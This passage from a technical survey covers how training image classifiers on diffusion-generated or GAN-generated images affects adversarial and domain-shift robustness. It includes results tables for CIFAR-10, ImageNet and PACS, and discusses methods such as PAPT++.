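$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta} L\big(C_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\Big[\max_{\delta} L\big(C_\theta(\hat x+\delta), C_0(\hat x)\big)\Big].$$

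The weight $\alpha$ sets the share of real images. The next table compares generators on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. For each generated image, the researchers also found the most similar image among the training, test and other generated images. Ideally, each group would contain the closest match a third of the time.

| Source of extra images | FID (lower is better) | Closest match in training / test / generated images | Robust accuracy |
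|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.44% |
| Blurry random images for each class | 117.62 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 55.37% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 15% / 15% / 70% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 28% / 27% / 45% | 58.17% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 3.15 | 29% / 29% / 42% | 60.73% |

StyleGAN2 has a better FID than the diffusion model, but its images are less helpful for training the classifier. Gowal and colleagues think that extra images need to be varied and to add something the training set lacks. Mixup images do not meet these criteria, since 90% of them have their closest match in the training set. Edited copies could have the same weakness, because each one keeps much of the latent code of a training image.

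The labels do not have to be very accurate. Training on labels from a classifier with only 74.47% accuracy still gave a robust accuracy of 58.15%. NaTra may need more accurate labels, because it searches for the copies whose labels are most likely to be wrong.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used better diffusion models to raise the scores further, reaching 70.69% on CIFAR-10 in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. They are a different team from the designers of VASA and NaTra.

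Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compare different amounts of data generated by a diffusion model. During training, they also push the classifier's features for an attacked image towards the diffusion model's features for the same picture. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Generated images | Network | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, with matched features |
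|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 84.62 | 55.27 | 57.71 |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 91.12 | 63.35 | 64.09 |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 92.44 | 67.31 | 67.86 |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 94.35 | 71.31 | 72.03 |

The networks and training times differ, so more data does not account for the whole rise. On ImageNet, with the same network and a budget of 4/255, four million generated images raised robust accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34%, and matching the features raised it to 56.42%. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 71.91% to 76.30%.

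All this computation takes place before deployment, as in AdvMix and NaTra. This timing also makes the classifier easier to test. Huang and colleagues note that RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that use randomness or optimisation when they classify an image, because adaptive attacks often break such defences. VASA-Defense uses both randomness and optimisation at that stage.

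### Diffusion models and natural variation

In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on generated images were much more vulnerable to adversarial and natural noise than those trained on real photographs. Combining real and generated images improved robustness.

One way to keep generated images realistic is to start from a photograph, as edited copies do. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) gives a diffusion model a class label and an altered real image, and uses the output as a new training image. The variations still have to suit the task. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), generated camouflage consistently helped more than ordinary image alterations when it resembled the camouflage in the target images.

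The closest recent relative of AdvMix is PAPT++. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAPT++*, use the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to look for pictures that the current classifier finds difficult. They adjust a small set of the model's weights with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{den}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}$ is the classifier's error on the generated images, so lowering the total favours difficult ones. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{den}}$ keeps the model close to 32 reference images per class so that it doesn't drift to another subject. For eight rounds, the program alternates between generating images and training the classifier.

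Xu and colleagues tested the method on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on one style at a time and tested on the other three. The "recognisable" column gives the share of generated images that CLIP, a separate image-and-text model, assigned to the intended class.

| Training | Recognisable | Accuracy on new styles |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | – | 46.60% |
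| PAPT++ without the search for difficult images | 93.1% | 72.67% |
| PAPT++ without the reference term | 61.8% | 70.65% |
| PAPT++ | 87.5% | 73.43% |

Generated images raise accuracy by almost 27 points, but searching for difficult ones contributes only 0.76 points, and 1.96 on a second collection. Much of the benefit probably comes from Stable Diffusion's earlier training on a huge range of pictures, which a StyleGAN trained only on faces lacks.

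As in AdvMix and NaTra, searching for difficult images lowers the share that is recognisable. It falls from 93.1% to 87.5%, and to 61.8% without the reference images. CLIP also makes mistakes, especially on unusual images, so some of the images it rejects may still have the right label.
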